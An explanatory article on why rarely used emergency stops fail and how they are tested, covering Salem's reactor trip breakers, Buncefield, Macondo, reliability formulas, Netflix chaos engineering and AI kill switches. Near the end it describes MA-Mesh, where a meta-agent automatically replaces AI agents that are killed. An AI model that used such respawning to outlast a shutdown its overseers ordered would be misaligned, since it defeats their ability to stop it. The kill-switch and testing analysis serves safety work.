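# Drills, chaos engineering and the testing of emergency shutdown, from reactors to AI systems

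## Why an emergency stop that is rarely used tends to fail

An emergency stop is a device or procedure that quickly halts a machine, plant or computer system that has become dangerous to keep running. Nuclear reactors, oil refineries, stock exchanges and household electrical circuits have them, and lawmakers in the United States have recently proposed requiring them for artificial intelligence. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes such a switch as a means of rapidly interrupting an AI system's operation or restricting the activities that contribute to a harmful incident.

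Drivers notice when their brakes weaken because they use them on every trip. An emergency stop, however, may go unused for years before a demand, the engineers' term for a real occasion when someone needs it, and a fault that develops in the meantime may produce no symptoms. The chemical, oil and gas industries therefore test their stops on a schedule, under two International Electrotechnical Commission standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. Software companies met the same problem later and developed their own methods, some of which involve deliberately causing failures.

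### The stop path

An emergency stop involves more than pressing a button. Someone or something must detect the problem, decide to stop, deliver the order to the right place, halt the system, and confirm that it has halted. These five steps make up the stop path, and a failure in any one of them is enough to defeat the stop.

When a water main bursts under a street, for example, a resident phones the utility about water coming up through the road (detect). The duty engineer chooses to shut off that section, knowing that some customers will lose their supply (decide). She sends a crew, who need a correct map, the right key and a valve they can reach (deliver). The crew closes the valve (halt) and checks that the water has stopped (confirm).

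The City of Raleigh's *Valve Exercising Program* (2018), which covers more than 70,000 water valves in and around the North Carolina city, exists because valves can become unusable between emergencies. Corrosion seizes valves that nobody turns, and road crews pave over or bury others. On some, the operating nut has broken and spins freely, so a worker could turn it and believe the valve had closed unless they checked whether water was still flowing. When one valve fails, crews have to close others further out, which takes longer and cuts off more customers. A failed part can thus lengthen the time to stop, meaning the time from the decision until the last affected process has ceased to act, even if the stop eventually succeeds.

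Shutting down an AI system follows the same path, but more parties own parts of it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that people can intervene at many levels, from a single chip or a whole data centre to the network connections through which the system acts, and that the developer may not control the switch at a given level. They suggest that anyone about to issue a shutdown order ask where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

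### Faults that nobody notices

An emergency stop can fail by triggering when nothing is wrong, which people notice because the lights go out or the plant shuts down. It can also lose the ability to act. The International Maritime Organization calls this a hidden failure, meaning a failure in equipment that must work on demand that operators and maintenance staff do not immediately notice. IADC's drilling lexicon reproduces the definition in its entry *Hidden Failure*, whose examples include standby equipment and backup power supplies.

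Household electrics offer unusually good figures on how common such failures are. A residual current device (RCD) cuts the supply when the current flowing into a circuit differs from the current flowing back, which means that some is leaking to earth, perhaps through a person. An RCD may go decades without being needed. The Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Field test of installed residual current devices in Denmark* (2009) reports that about 7% of almost 1,000 RCDs, mostly in homes, did not work properly when staff of two electricity companies measured their tripping times. The share was almost 11% for an older type, which installers could fit until 1994, and 2% for the newer type. The authority attributed the difference to ageing but said other factors might contribute.

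Every RCD has a test button. In Denmark 39 of the faulty devices, more than half of them, still tripped when someone pressed it, which would have falsely reassured their owners. In Britain, the Electrical Safety Council's *RCDs put to the test* (2007) found over 96% of 607 devices fully functional and concluded that regular use of the button would have exposed most or all of the others. The findings may differ partly because of what counted as a fault. The Danish inspectors timed the trip against a European standard, and pressing the button does not show a householder that a device trips too slowly. The great majority of the British householders admitted that they had never pressed it.

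Someone had deliberately shorted out six of the failed British devices, at least a quarter of the total, to stop nuisance tripping; these six had not worn out. A stop that acts too often can therefore develop a hidden failure, because it annoys people and they bypass it.

### How a working stop decays

Corrosion and wear are the obvious causes of hidden failure. Others leave every component intact.

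An emergency stop can fail because its surroundings have changed, even if the stop itself has not. Raleigh's paved-over valves may still turn, but the pavement blocks access to them. In process plants, the automatic shutdown equipment, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, used to be largely isolated. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) warns that these systems increasingly have network connections, so a cybersecurity weakness can now disable a safety function.

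The 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows how an emergency stop can fail when a change to it goes unexamined. On the night of 10 December, petrol was flowing into a storage tank that had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck, as it had done repeatedly since August, and the switch did not work. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) recounts from the official inquiry that the switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, but had none because the supplier had never explained what the padlock was for. Petrol overflowed, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded. HSE's *Buncefield response*, from the British safety regulator, reports that more than 40 people were injured, nobody died, and five companies were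 convicted and paid almost £10m in fines and costs.

The switch was a recent model. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that the site had installed it without assessing the change, that it had passed maintenance tests although the operating staff thought it didn't work, and that nobody really understood how it worked. When staff distrust a stop that passes its tests, it deserves a closer look than this one got.

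Emergency stops also depend on people, who leave or lose practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on the loss of unused skills. The loss was negligible immediately after training but averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the typical person at about the 8th percentile of the freshly trained. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which hints that the ability to decide to stop may be more fragile than the ability to carry out the stop. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 457 reports on skills with a motor component, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered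 short periods.

Staff turnover erodes the ability to use an emergency stop faster than forgetting does, because a new manager has never had the skill. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) advises organisations to repeat their exercises periodically and after every organisational change.

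An emergency stop can fail even when nothing has malfunctioned. Passwords, digital certificates and access rights often expire, and security teams routinely close unused accounts, which may include the one kept for emergencies. Telephone lists also go out of date.

The last form of decay, and the hardest to see, is that the stop comes to depend on the thing it must stop. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching material on reliability from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treat a shared power supply as one more part that must work, because its loss can disable all the others at once. Spare equipment helps less than one would expect against such a shared cause. In one of their examples, a safety function has three devices and needs any two of them. If one failure in ten disables all three together, these shared failures account for about 87% of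 the remaining chance that the function fails.

Software shutdown tools tend to become dependent on other systems over time. Engineers move a tool onto the company's main platform because it is easier to maintain there, and the tool then needs the platform's network and login service. It will pass a test on an ordinary day but fail when the platform itself is the problem. Only a test run without the platform could reveal this in advance.

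### The arithmetic of a hidden fault

How often should one test? The standard answer begins with the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the stop does not work at the moment someone needs it. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ (lambda) and testers check the stop at regular intervals of length τ (tau), repairing whatever they find. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, set out the derivation. Immediately after a test the stop works for certain. After a time t without testing, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt stays below about 0.1. So the chance climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λτ, falls back to zero at the next test, and climbs again. Its average is half its peak:

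average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

If λ is 0.1 a year, or one hidden failure every ten years on average, a stop tested yearly will fail 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, of the times it is needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4% with the same equipment. The table adds longer intervals, for which the shortcut overstates the average and the full expression is necessary.

| Time between tests | Shortcut λτ/2 | Exact average | Chance of being broken at the end of the interval |
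|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Five years | 25% | 21% | 39% |
| Ten years | 50% | 37% | 63% |

After ten years without a test, the stop is more likely broken than not. IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four levels by their average probability of failure. With yearly tests, the stop's average is 5%, which puts it in the least demanding level, from 1% to 10%. Monthly tests move the same equipment up one level.

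The formula also shows why testing can feel pointless. At this failure rate, a yearly test would pass nine or ten times on average before it first found a fault. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with more reliable equipment, the first failure comes after about 56 years of yearly tests. When a test does find a fault, the fault has typically been there for half the interval between tests, so if a yearly test finds a dead switch, the plant probably ran for about six months without protection.

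The calculation so far treats the stop as a single item. Lundteigen and Rausand divide an automatic safety function into a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, and add up the three chances of failure, since the loss of any one defeats the function. The same reasoning applies to the five links of the stop path. If each link developed hidden failures at a rate of 0.1 a year and testers checked all five every year, the stop would fail in about one demand in five. If they checked only the halting mechanism for ten years, the chance that at least one of the other four links had failed by then would be 98%.

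Those numbers depend on assumptions that real stops often violate. The failure rate λ must be constant, but ageing raises it, as the older Danish RCDs suggest. Failures must be independent, which a shared power supply prevents. Each test must find every fault, and each repair must leave the equipment as good as new. The need for a stop must also be unrelated to whether the stop is working, which is not the case if the event that causes the emergency also disables the stop. Nearly every departure from these assumptions, other than setting λ too high, makes the true probability of failure higher than λτ/2.

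The formula also requires a value for λ, the rate of dangerous failures. Green and Bell estimate it from 14 dangerous failures among 750 devices of one kind over ten years. A company with a single shutdown procedure for a single computing platform has no such population. For that kind of stop, the formula is better for showing that doubling the test interval roughly doubles the risk than for producing percentages to quote.

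### Kinds of test, and the links they reach

A proof test checks equipment. IEC 61511, as quoted by Green and Bell, defines it as a periodic test that detects dangerous hidden failures so that a repair can restore the system to new condition, or as close to it as is practical. Grance and colleagues use "test" for systems and their components and "exercise" for events that rehearse a plan, though they acknowledge that many people treat the two as synonyms. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one specific function within one organisation and often serves to keep skills current. Game days and chaos experiments come from the software industry. The table shows which links each of the five kinds exercises.

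| Kind of test | What happens | Links it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test | On a schedule, technicians simulate the dangerous condition or trigger the stop, and check the response | Deliver, halt and confirm; detect as well if the test starts at the sensor; seldom a human decision |
| Tabletop exercise | The responsible people discuss a scenario, and nobody switches anything off | Decide; the other links only in conversation |
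| Drill | The people who must decide and act rehearse the stop | Decide and deliver; halt and confirm only if the drill ends in a real stop |
| Game day | A team causes a real failure at a planned time and practises the response | Detect, decide and deliver; halt and confirm if the response includes the stop |
| Chaos experiment | Engineers put a controlled fault into a running system to test a stated prediction about its behaviour | Whichever links the fault touches, most often detection and the automatic response |

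A tabletop exercise can reveal that two managers each believe the other has the authority to order a shutdown, which no proof test of a valve or server will show, but it won't find a seized valve. Cost favours less disruptive tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, observe that testing a sensor need not disturb production, but testing the valve or breaker at the end of the chain may interrupt it, which gives operators a motive to test less often. They add that some conditions can't be created for a test, since nobody would start a fire on an offshore platform to check its fire detectors, so even a thorough test can miss faults.

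Tests can also create faults, either by straining the equipment or because someone makes a mistake in putting it back. The American Water Works Association's advice, quoted in *Valve Exercising Program* (Phillips, 2023), is therefore to operate a valve through a full cycle and then return it to its normal position. At Buncefield, the missing padlock was part of this second step. It was meant to hold the check lever in a position where the switch could work.

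## Reactor trip breakers at Salem in 1983 and the blowout preventer at Macondo in 2010

Two of the assumptions behind λτ/2, that tests find every fault and that failures are independent, did not hold at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey in February 1983. Twice in four days, the automatic shutdown equipment failed to shut down the Unit 1 reactor, and operators shut it down by hand. Nobody noticed the first failure until after the second. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated at length, and its documents describe both what the plant had been testing and what failed.

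### Two ways to open a breaker

Electric power holds this type of reactor's control rods above the core. Cutting the power lets the rods drop in and stops the nuclear reaction, which engineers call a reactor trip or scram. At Salem the power ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one was enough to trip the reactor.

The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the events, describes two devices that could open each breaker. The undervoltage release held its latch as long as its coil had power. When the protection system cut that power, the latch was supposed to let go and a lever would open the breaker. The shunt release opened the breaker when its coil received power. A power cut therefore triggers an undervoltage release but disables a shunt release.

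Because of this difference, Westinghouse, which designed the system, sent the automatic signal only to the undervoltage release. According to its letter, reproduced in Rosa's *Independent Verification of the Operability of Reactor Trip Breaker Shunt and Under-Voltage*, the standard commercial breaker came with only a shunt release. Westinghouse added the undervoltage release to meet nuclear requirements and kept the shunt release to avoid redesigning the breaker. Since the shunt release was already there, the engineers wired it to the manual switch in the control room, so that the switch operated both releases.

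| Command or test at Salem before March 1983 | Undervoltage release | Shunt release |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic signal from the protection system | Yes | No |
| Manual switch in the control room | Yes | Yes |
| Test of each breaker every two months | Yes | No |
| Weekly exercise of the breakers | No | Yes |

A successful manual trip showed that at least one of the two releases worked, but not which one. The weekly exercise could therefore succeed indefinitely while the only release the automatic signal used was stuck.

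### The failure that nobody saw

On 22 February Unit 1 was starting up, at 20% power, when it lost an electrical supply that controlled the flow of water to its steam generators. The water level fell and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators had spent about the previous 20 seconds assessing the situation, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. According to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's report to the agency's commissioners, the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. The manual trip came only about three seconds after the automatic signal, and it worked.

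Three days later, at 12% power, the water level fell again, and again both breakers stayed closed. This time the operators took about 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, because they checked their instruments before acting on the alarm. They did not realise for about half an hour that the automatic system had failed. When the NRC interviewed them, they could not say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the protection system had ordered a trip or that the breakers had opened.

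The reactor was not damaged on either occasion, but the NRC analysis estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 430 for each event, assuming that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten.

The first failure went unnoticed largely because the reactor had shut down. The manual trip came three seconds after the automatic signal, so only the computer's timed printout could show which of them had opened the breakers. The operators had also cleared the alarm panel without noting which signal came first. The plant's review focused on why they had tripped the reactor manually. Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and the reviewers were not familiar with the timing entries on the printout. They looked at the printout again on 26 February, after NRC staff arrived and asked questions.

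Every real demand for an emergency shutdown also tests the shutdown system. At Salem, the automatic trip failed such a test on 22 February 1983, but nobody read the record of the failure, and the utility restarted the reactor with the trip still broken.

### Why routine testing missed the fault

The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage releases, whose latches were binding. The utility had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, and said it hadn't known of two Westinghouse bulletins from 1974 that recommended it. It had also left the breakers off its master list of equipment. When technicians worked on them in January 1983, the work order classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review it.

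The utility had tested the breakers regularly, though. Each month it tripped one of the two through the undervoltage release, so each breaker was tested this way every two months, in addition to the weekly exercises of the shunt release. The NRC staff judged this programme ineffective, and some of it may have been harmful. Dircks lists repeated operation of the breakers, which nicked the latch surfaces, among the likely contributors to the failure. The staff later rejected a proposal to continue the weekly exercises because they would cause more wear.

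The two-monthly test checked the right device, but the fault was intermittent. Both breakers opened properly on 20 February and failed on 22 and 25 February. After technicians lubricated the releases, they could not make the breakers fail again. A pass-or-fail test is poor at catching a mechanism that sticks only on some days.

There had been earlier warnings at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, where a breaker failed a test in August 1982. Another Unit 2 breaker failed to open on a real signal on 6 January 1983, but the second breaker in the pair worked and the reactor tripped. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the NRC's follow-up, notes that the agency and Westinghouse had already received reports of similar single failures. When spare equipment keeps a plant safe, the failure of one part is easy to treat as a minor repair. After the January failure, technicians cleaned, lubricated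 and readjusted the releases, including those on Unit 1, under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, but Unit 1's breakers failed less than seven weeks later.

The NRC responded partly by changing the pass criterion for replacement releases. The utility had proposed accepting a release that failed during testing if it then completed a longer run of successful trips. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), consultants to the agency called this "wholly inappropriate" because even one failure suggested a severe problem in the mechanism. The final procedure required ten trips, half an hour apart, with no failures.

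The new procedure also required technicians to measure the force needed to lift the bar that opens the breaker and the force that the undervoltage release could deliver. They had to declare the breaker inoperable if the release could not deliver at least twice the force needed. During the investigation, consultants found that one Unit 1 breaker needed 38 ounces of force, above the manufacturer's limit of 31, although the utility later reported that all four Unit 1 breakers met the limit. Such measurements can reveal that a breaker is getting stiffer while it still passes every functional test. The timing tests that the NRC required can also reveal this, since technicians could compare each result with earlier ones.

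### Two breakers, one cause

If each of two breakers is broken 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both should be broken at once only 0.25% of the time. At Salem they failed together twice. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Salem's breakers had the same design and similarly worn latches, and had missed the same maintenance. They also shared the January repair, in which technicians treated all of Unit 1's releases the same way. The March status report listed corrosion from improper lubrication in January as a possible contributor, though the April evaluation no longer included it.

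Reliability engineers describe the problem with β (beta), the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partners. If β is 0.1, one breaker failure in ten disables both breakers. As before, λ is the rate of hidden failures in a single breaker and τ is the time between tests.

Failures that affect one breaker alone occur at a rate of (1 − β)λ. At time t after a test, the chance that such failures have broken both breakers is about ((1 − β)λt)². Averaging this over the whole interval between tests gives ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. Shared failures occur at a rate of βλ, and because one of them is enough to defeat the pair, they follow the same rule as a single device and contribute βλτ/2. Adding the two gives

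average probability that both breakers fail on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With λτ = 0.1, as in the earlier example of yearly tests, and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.09²/3, or about 0.3%, and the second is 0.1 × 0.1/2, or 0.5%. The pair fails on a little under 0.8% of demands, mostly because of the one failure in ten that disables both breakers.

| β | Both fail separately | Both fail from one cause | Total |
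|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared causes) | 0.33% | 0% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.5% | 0.77% |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 (every cause shared) | 0% | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row of the table, the second breaker adds nothing. With β at 0.1, a third identical breaker would cut separate failures to about 0.02% but leave shared failures at 0.5%. Halving the time between tests would reduce the total for two breakers to about 0.3%, provided the tests can find the shared fault.

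β is hard to estimate, since shared failures of good equipment are rare. The NRC analysis of Salem gives some idea of the values that analysts have used. Its standard model gave the first breaker a 0.15% chance of failing, but gave the second a 19% chance once the first had failed. Together these make the chance of a double failure about 1 in 3,500. If the breakers were independent, the same 0.15% for each would make it about 1 in 440,000. The assumption about shared causes thus changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred, which is much more than any plausible dispute about the quality of a single breaker.

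NRC staff made two calculations of how often plants needed to test their trip breakers, one treating the two breakers as a single system and the other treating them as independent. At a June 1983 meeting recorded in the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole suggested that the staff look for common-cause failures in all reactor safety systems instead of concentrating on the trip system.

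The β model treats a shared failure as a single event that disables both breakers at once, but wear and dried-out lubricant act gradually and at slightly different speeds. The first breaker to stick is therefore a warning about the second. Salem had such a warning from Unit 2 in January, and the useful response would have been to find out why the latch had bound and whether the other breakers were deteriorating in the same way.

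### Testing each route by itself

In July 1981, after a problem at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the NRC had recommended that every nuclear plant test the undervoltage and shunt releases separately. Westinghouse objected in April 1982, arguing that the tests would burden utilities with "no safety benefit" because its safety analysis did not rely on the shunt release. It added that the tests would require either a redesigned circuit or temporary wiring, and that both could damage a reliable system.

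The objection about temporary wiring deserved an answer, as the missing padlock at Buncefield would later show. Faust Rosa, who headed the NRC branch responsible for instrumentation, set out a sequence that guarded against leaving the shunt release disabled:

1. Close the breaker and remove the fuse that supplies the shunt release.
2. Operate the manual trip. If the breaker opens, the undervoltage release works.
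3. Put the fuse back and close the breaker again.
4. Press a test switch that powers only the shunt release. If the breaker opens, the shunt release works and the fuse is back in place.
5. Operate the manual trip again and check, from an indicator light, that the switch sends power to the shunt release.

The fourth step tests both the release and the restored circuit, so a technician who forgot the fuse would find out before leaving. Rosa argued more broadly that without such tests, a plant might run for its normal 40-year life with no one confirming that one of the two releases worked.

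Ten months after Westinghouse's letter, Salem's operators used the shunt release to stop the reactor, which counts heavily against the letter's claim of no safety benefit. Even so, the tests Rosa wanted might not have prevented the failure. The part that stuck was the undervoltage release, which Salem was already testing by itself, and Rosa proposed a test only every 18 months. Westinghouse's more serious mistake was to claim that routine tests would detect any fault that could stop the voltage from being cut. Its analysis covered the electrical command but not the movement of the latch, which stayed in place at Salem even though the protection system had cut the voltage.

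Before Unit 1 could restart, the NRC required a new set of tests.

| When | What technicians had to test |
|---|---|
| In the 24 hours before each startup | The undervoltage release, through the protection system; the shunt release, from the control room; the manual trip switches |
| Every month | The undervoltage release, with its response time; the shunt release |
| Every six months, including the bypass breakers | Response time, three times; the force needed to lift the trip bar; the force from the undervoltage release; the voltage at which it lets go; then cleaning, lubrication and adjustment, followed by the same measurements again |

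Tripping the reactor by hand depends on people, so they needed testing too. The utility trained all 56 of its licensed staff and gave them a written exam. The NRC checked five papers, and only one correctly listed the seven steps for a manual trip. The NRC considered a written exam insufficient anyway, and the utility agreed to have every operator perform the steps, in order, in the control room or a simulator before the restart. It also agreed to replace the switches with ones whose handles would not come off.

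In July 1983 the NRC extended the lessons to other plants in a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", the industry's term for a disturbance in which the automatic shutdown fails. The agency asked utilities to review every unplanned trip before restarting, to test equipment after maintenance, and to connect the shunt release to the automatic signal in plants that lacked the connection. In a follow-up document, it confirmed that plants had to test the different trip devices independently while running. In a supplement to the letter, also titled *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992), the NRC dropped the requirements for life testing and for periodically replacing breakers or their parts.

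Connecting both releases to the automatic signal made the trip more reliable but made a broken release harder to notice, because an automatic trip would now succeed if either device worked, as a manual trip always had. Independent testing therefore became more necessary. The same holds for any stop with a backup. Each route needs its own test, with the other routes disabled or with a record good enough to show which one acted, and the test has to end with proof that the disabled routes are working again. Such tests might still have missed an intermittent fault at Salem, which is why the force and timing measurements mattered as well.

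### A stop that met the wrong conditions

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and, as Business Insurance (2014) reports, released more than 4 million barrels of oil. The rig's emergency stop was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams on the sea floor. As a last resort it could force blades through the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, known as the blue and yellow pods, could operate it.

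Both pods had hidden failures. In the blue pod, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, found disconnected wires and a battery too drained to operate its valve. The crew had no way to monitor the battery from the rig. In the yellow pod, the CSB found a wrongly wired solenoid, an electrically operated valve. Investigators verified the wiring error by taking solenoids apart, according to the CSB's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014). The CSB also records successful tests of the automatic emergency function on the yellow pod, so passing a test did not prove that the wiring was right.

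These faults differed from each other, unlike the matching latches at Salem, but they had a common origin. The crew regularly tested the parts of the preventer used in everyday drilling, but WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* reports the CSB's finding that neither BP, the well's operator, nor Transocean, which ran the rig, had regularly inspected or tested the emergency systems for hidden failures. Those systems were already compromised when the preventer went down to the well. Frequent use of the drilling parts had created confidence in the unused emergency systems, much as the weekly exercises had at Salem.

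The preventer probably failed because of the drill pipe inside it, not the wiring or the battery. The pipe had buckled and sat off-centre, so the blades could not cut all the way through. The CSB concluded that, even with the wiring errors, the preventer could probably have sealed the well if the pipe had been straight. Other investigators had already examined the equipment, and BP maintained that the CSB's core findings were consistent with theirs in blaming several causes and several companies.

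The bent pipe is harder to test for than the dead battery. A routine check of the electronics would have found the battery, and a more thorough one would have found the wiring fault. Neither would have shown whether the blades could close on a buckled pipe, because crews do not cut the drill pipe they are working with to test the blades. A proof test on a straight pipe, or on no pipe at all, measures the probability of failure only under those conditions, and applying the λτ/2 formula to a real demand assumes that the conditions are the same. WorkBoat quotes a warning that the drilling crew would be unlikely to detect such buckling and that it could disable the preventer even at companies that maintain their equipment to a high standard. The warning adds that there are straightforward ways to avoid buckling once someone has recognised it as a hazard.

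## Chaos engineering at Netflix

Nobody managed to test the Macondo blowout preventer under real operating conditions, because the drilling crew could not cut their own drill pipe to check the blades. Netflix can test its live streaming service by breaking part of it on purpose, watching the effect on customers and then restoring the part. It has done this since about 2011, and its engineers developed the practice into a method called chaos engineering. Chaos engineering usually aims to show that a service keeps running when it loses parts, whereas a shutdown test has to show that the whole system stops.

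### From Chaos Monkey to Chaos Kong

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites the computer scientist Jim Gray's advice that companies install proven hardware and software and then leave it alone. Netflix could not follow this advice because its engineers changed code and settings hundreds of times a day, and any change could disable a safeguard that had worked the day before. In terms of λτ/2, the rate λ of hidden failures was high, so the interval τ between tests had to be short.

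The first tool was Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down some of the virtual machines running the live service. (A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one.) Chaos Monkey runs only in working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. The aim was to push engineers to design services that keep working when any one machine is lost, and Basiri and colleagues report that all Netflix engineers now do this routinely.

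Chaos Kong simulates the loss of a whole region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. Netflix rented computers from Amazon in three regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. It could not switch off an Amazon region, so about once a month its engineers pretended that one had failed and redirected its customers' requests to the other two, which is called failover. This tests the failover but not the detection of a real loss, since the engineers already know which region is supposed to be down. Other companies were running similar exercises, including Amazon and Google with their game days and Facebook with its storm drills.

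### The method

Chaos engineers run their experiments in production, meaning on the live system that customers use. Netflix's bookmarks service, which stores the point where a viewer stopped watching, shows how an experiment works.

1. Choose a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many videos start playing each second, because this reflects whether customers can watch anything. The number rises and falls predictably over the day.
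2. Predict that the measure will hold. Without bookmarks, a video should start from the beginning, which is annoying but doesn't stop anyone from watching.
3. Inject a realistic fault. Here, software makes requests to the bookmarks service fail. Records of past outages suggest other faults to try.
4. Compare a test group with a control group. Engineers assign a small share of users to the two groups and inject the fault for only one of them. A busy evening affects both groups alike, so a difference between them points to the fault.
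5. Limit the blast radius, here by keeping the groups small.
6. Abort if harm appears.

If fewer videos start in the test group, the prediction was wrong and the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP, which carries out these steps. If 180 servers handle the requests that depend on bookmarks, for example, ChAP creates two copies of that group with two servers each and randomly sends 1% of users to each copy. It then labels every request from the users sent to one copy so that their calls to the bookmarks service fail. Because the copies are otherwise identical, engineers can compare the health of the servers as well as what the users experience.

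Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was typically five minutes old, too old for aborting a harmful experiment in time, so the team built a separate feed that reported the number of successful and failed video starts every second. ChAP stops an experiment automatically if the harm looks excessive. It runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, never during a failover, and never on more than 5% of a region's traffic in total.

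The automatic abort is itself an emergency stop, and like the household RCDs that people bypassed, it tripped too often. Errors are rare in normal service, so a single television that failed repeatedly could make a group look unhealthy. The team had to raise the threshold substantially, which reduced false alarms but let real harm grow larger before the abort triggered.

### What the automated platform ran and found

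At first, engineers had to design their own experiments in ChAP, and only a few teams used it regularly. The team then built Monocle, a service that maps which services call which others and generates experiments automatically. For each call it can create an outright failure, a delay just short of the timeout (how long the caller waits before giving up) and a delay just beyond it. It ranks the experiments with a formula:

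priority = type of call × share of traffic × (1 + retries) × linked components × type of fault × safety

The type of call counts 100 if the surrounding software can supply a substitute response, known as a fallback, and 1 for a plain call. The share of incoming requests that use the call counts 1,000 at 10% or more, 100 between 1% and 10%, 10 between 0.1% and 1%, and 0 below that. An outright failure counts 3, the shorter delay 2 and the longer delay 1. Safety counts +1 or −1. For example, if half of all requests use a call with a fallback, one retry and one linked component, an outright failure with a safety value of +1 scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 600,000.

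Monocle runs only experiments with a positive score. A call that lacks a fallback gets −1 for safety, so Monocle never makes it fail, which is sensible when the failure is known to hurt customers. A call that fewer than 0.1% of requests use scores zero whatever the other factors are, so Monocle never tests it either. An emergency stop is also rarely used, so a team that adopted this ranking would keep testing its busiest connections and never test its shutdown command.

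The experiments exposed several wrongly set timeouts and several services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Each such call occupies a thread, which can handle only one call at a time, and the default was ten threads. Ten threads can finish about 11 calls a second if each call takes 900 milliseconds, compared with 200 a second if each takes 50 milliseconds. The threads filled up, the software rejected further calls, and for a time it served fallbacks to everyone. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout. Some mismatched timeouts became visible as soon as Monocle displayed the settings side by side, before anyone ran an experiment.

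Basiri and colleagues work at Netflix and give no totals, so their account doesn't show how many outages the platform prevented. They do describe a failure that their experiments missed. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, which the engineers had not simulated. A test on a straight pipe would likewise have missed what happened at Macondo. The platform also struggled to detect problems affecting small groups of users. If every television of an uncommon brand stopped working, the total number of video starts would barely change.

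### Chaos experiments on AI agents

By 2026 researchers were applying chaos engineering to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by itself, using tools such as web searches or databases. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering principles in evaluating such agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured whether agents recovered from tool failures deliberately introduced while they worked. Of these failures, 30% were timeouts, 25% were server errors, 20% were refusals due to too many requests, 15% were network failures, and the rest were damaged or empty responses.

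AgentChaos, a tool from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), alters the language model's own responses. In tests with 65 kinds of fault, every system got worse, and pass rates fell by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated or empty responses did more harm than more severe faults because they spread undetected. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

The choice of faults limits what such tests can prove. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on public reports from the software site GitHub. Because those reports are not a fair sample, it warns readers to treat the result as a stress test, not a certification.

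*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) is the most relevant to shutdown, because one of the faults it tests kills agents at random. In its system, several agents share a task and a program monitors each one. If an agent doesn't respond in time, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with the same role. The table shows the share of tasks in building graphical software that each system completed.

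| System | Share completed normally | Share completed when agents are killed at random |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 66% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, a team of agents | 71% | 7% |
| EvoMAC, a team of agents | 73% | 48% |
| MA-Mesh, a team with automatic replacement | 75% | 71% |

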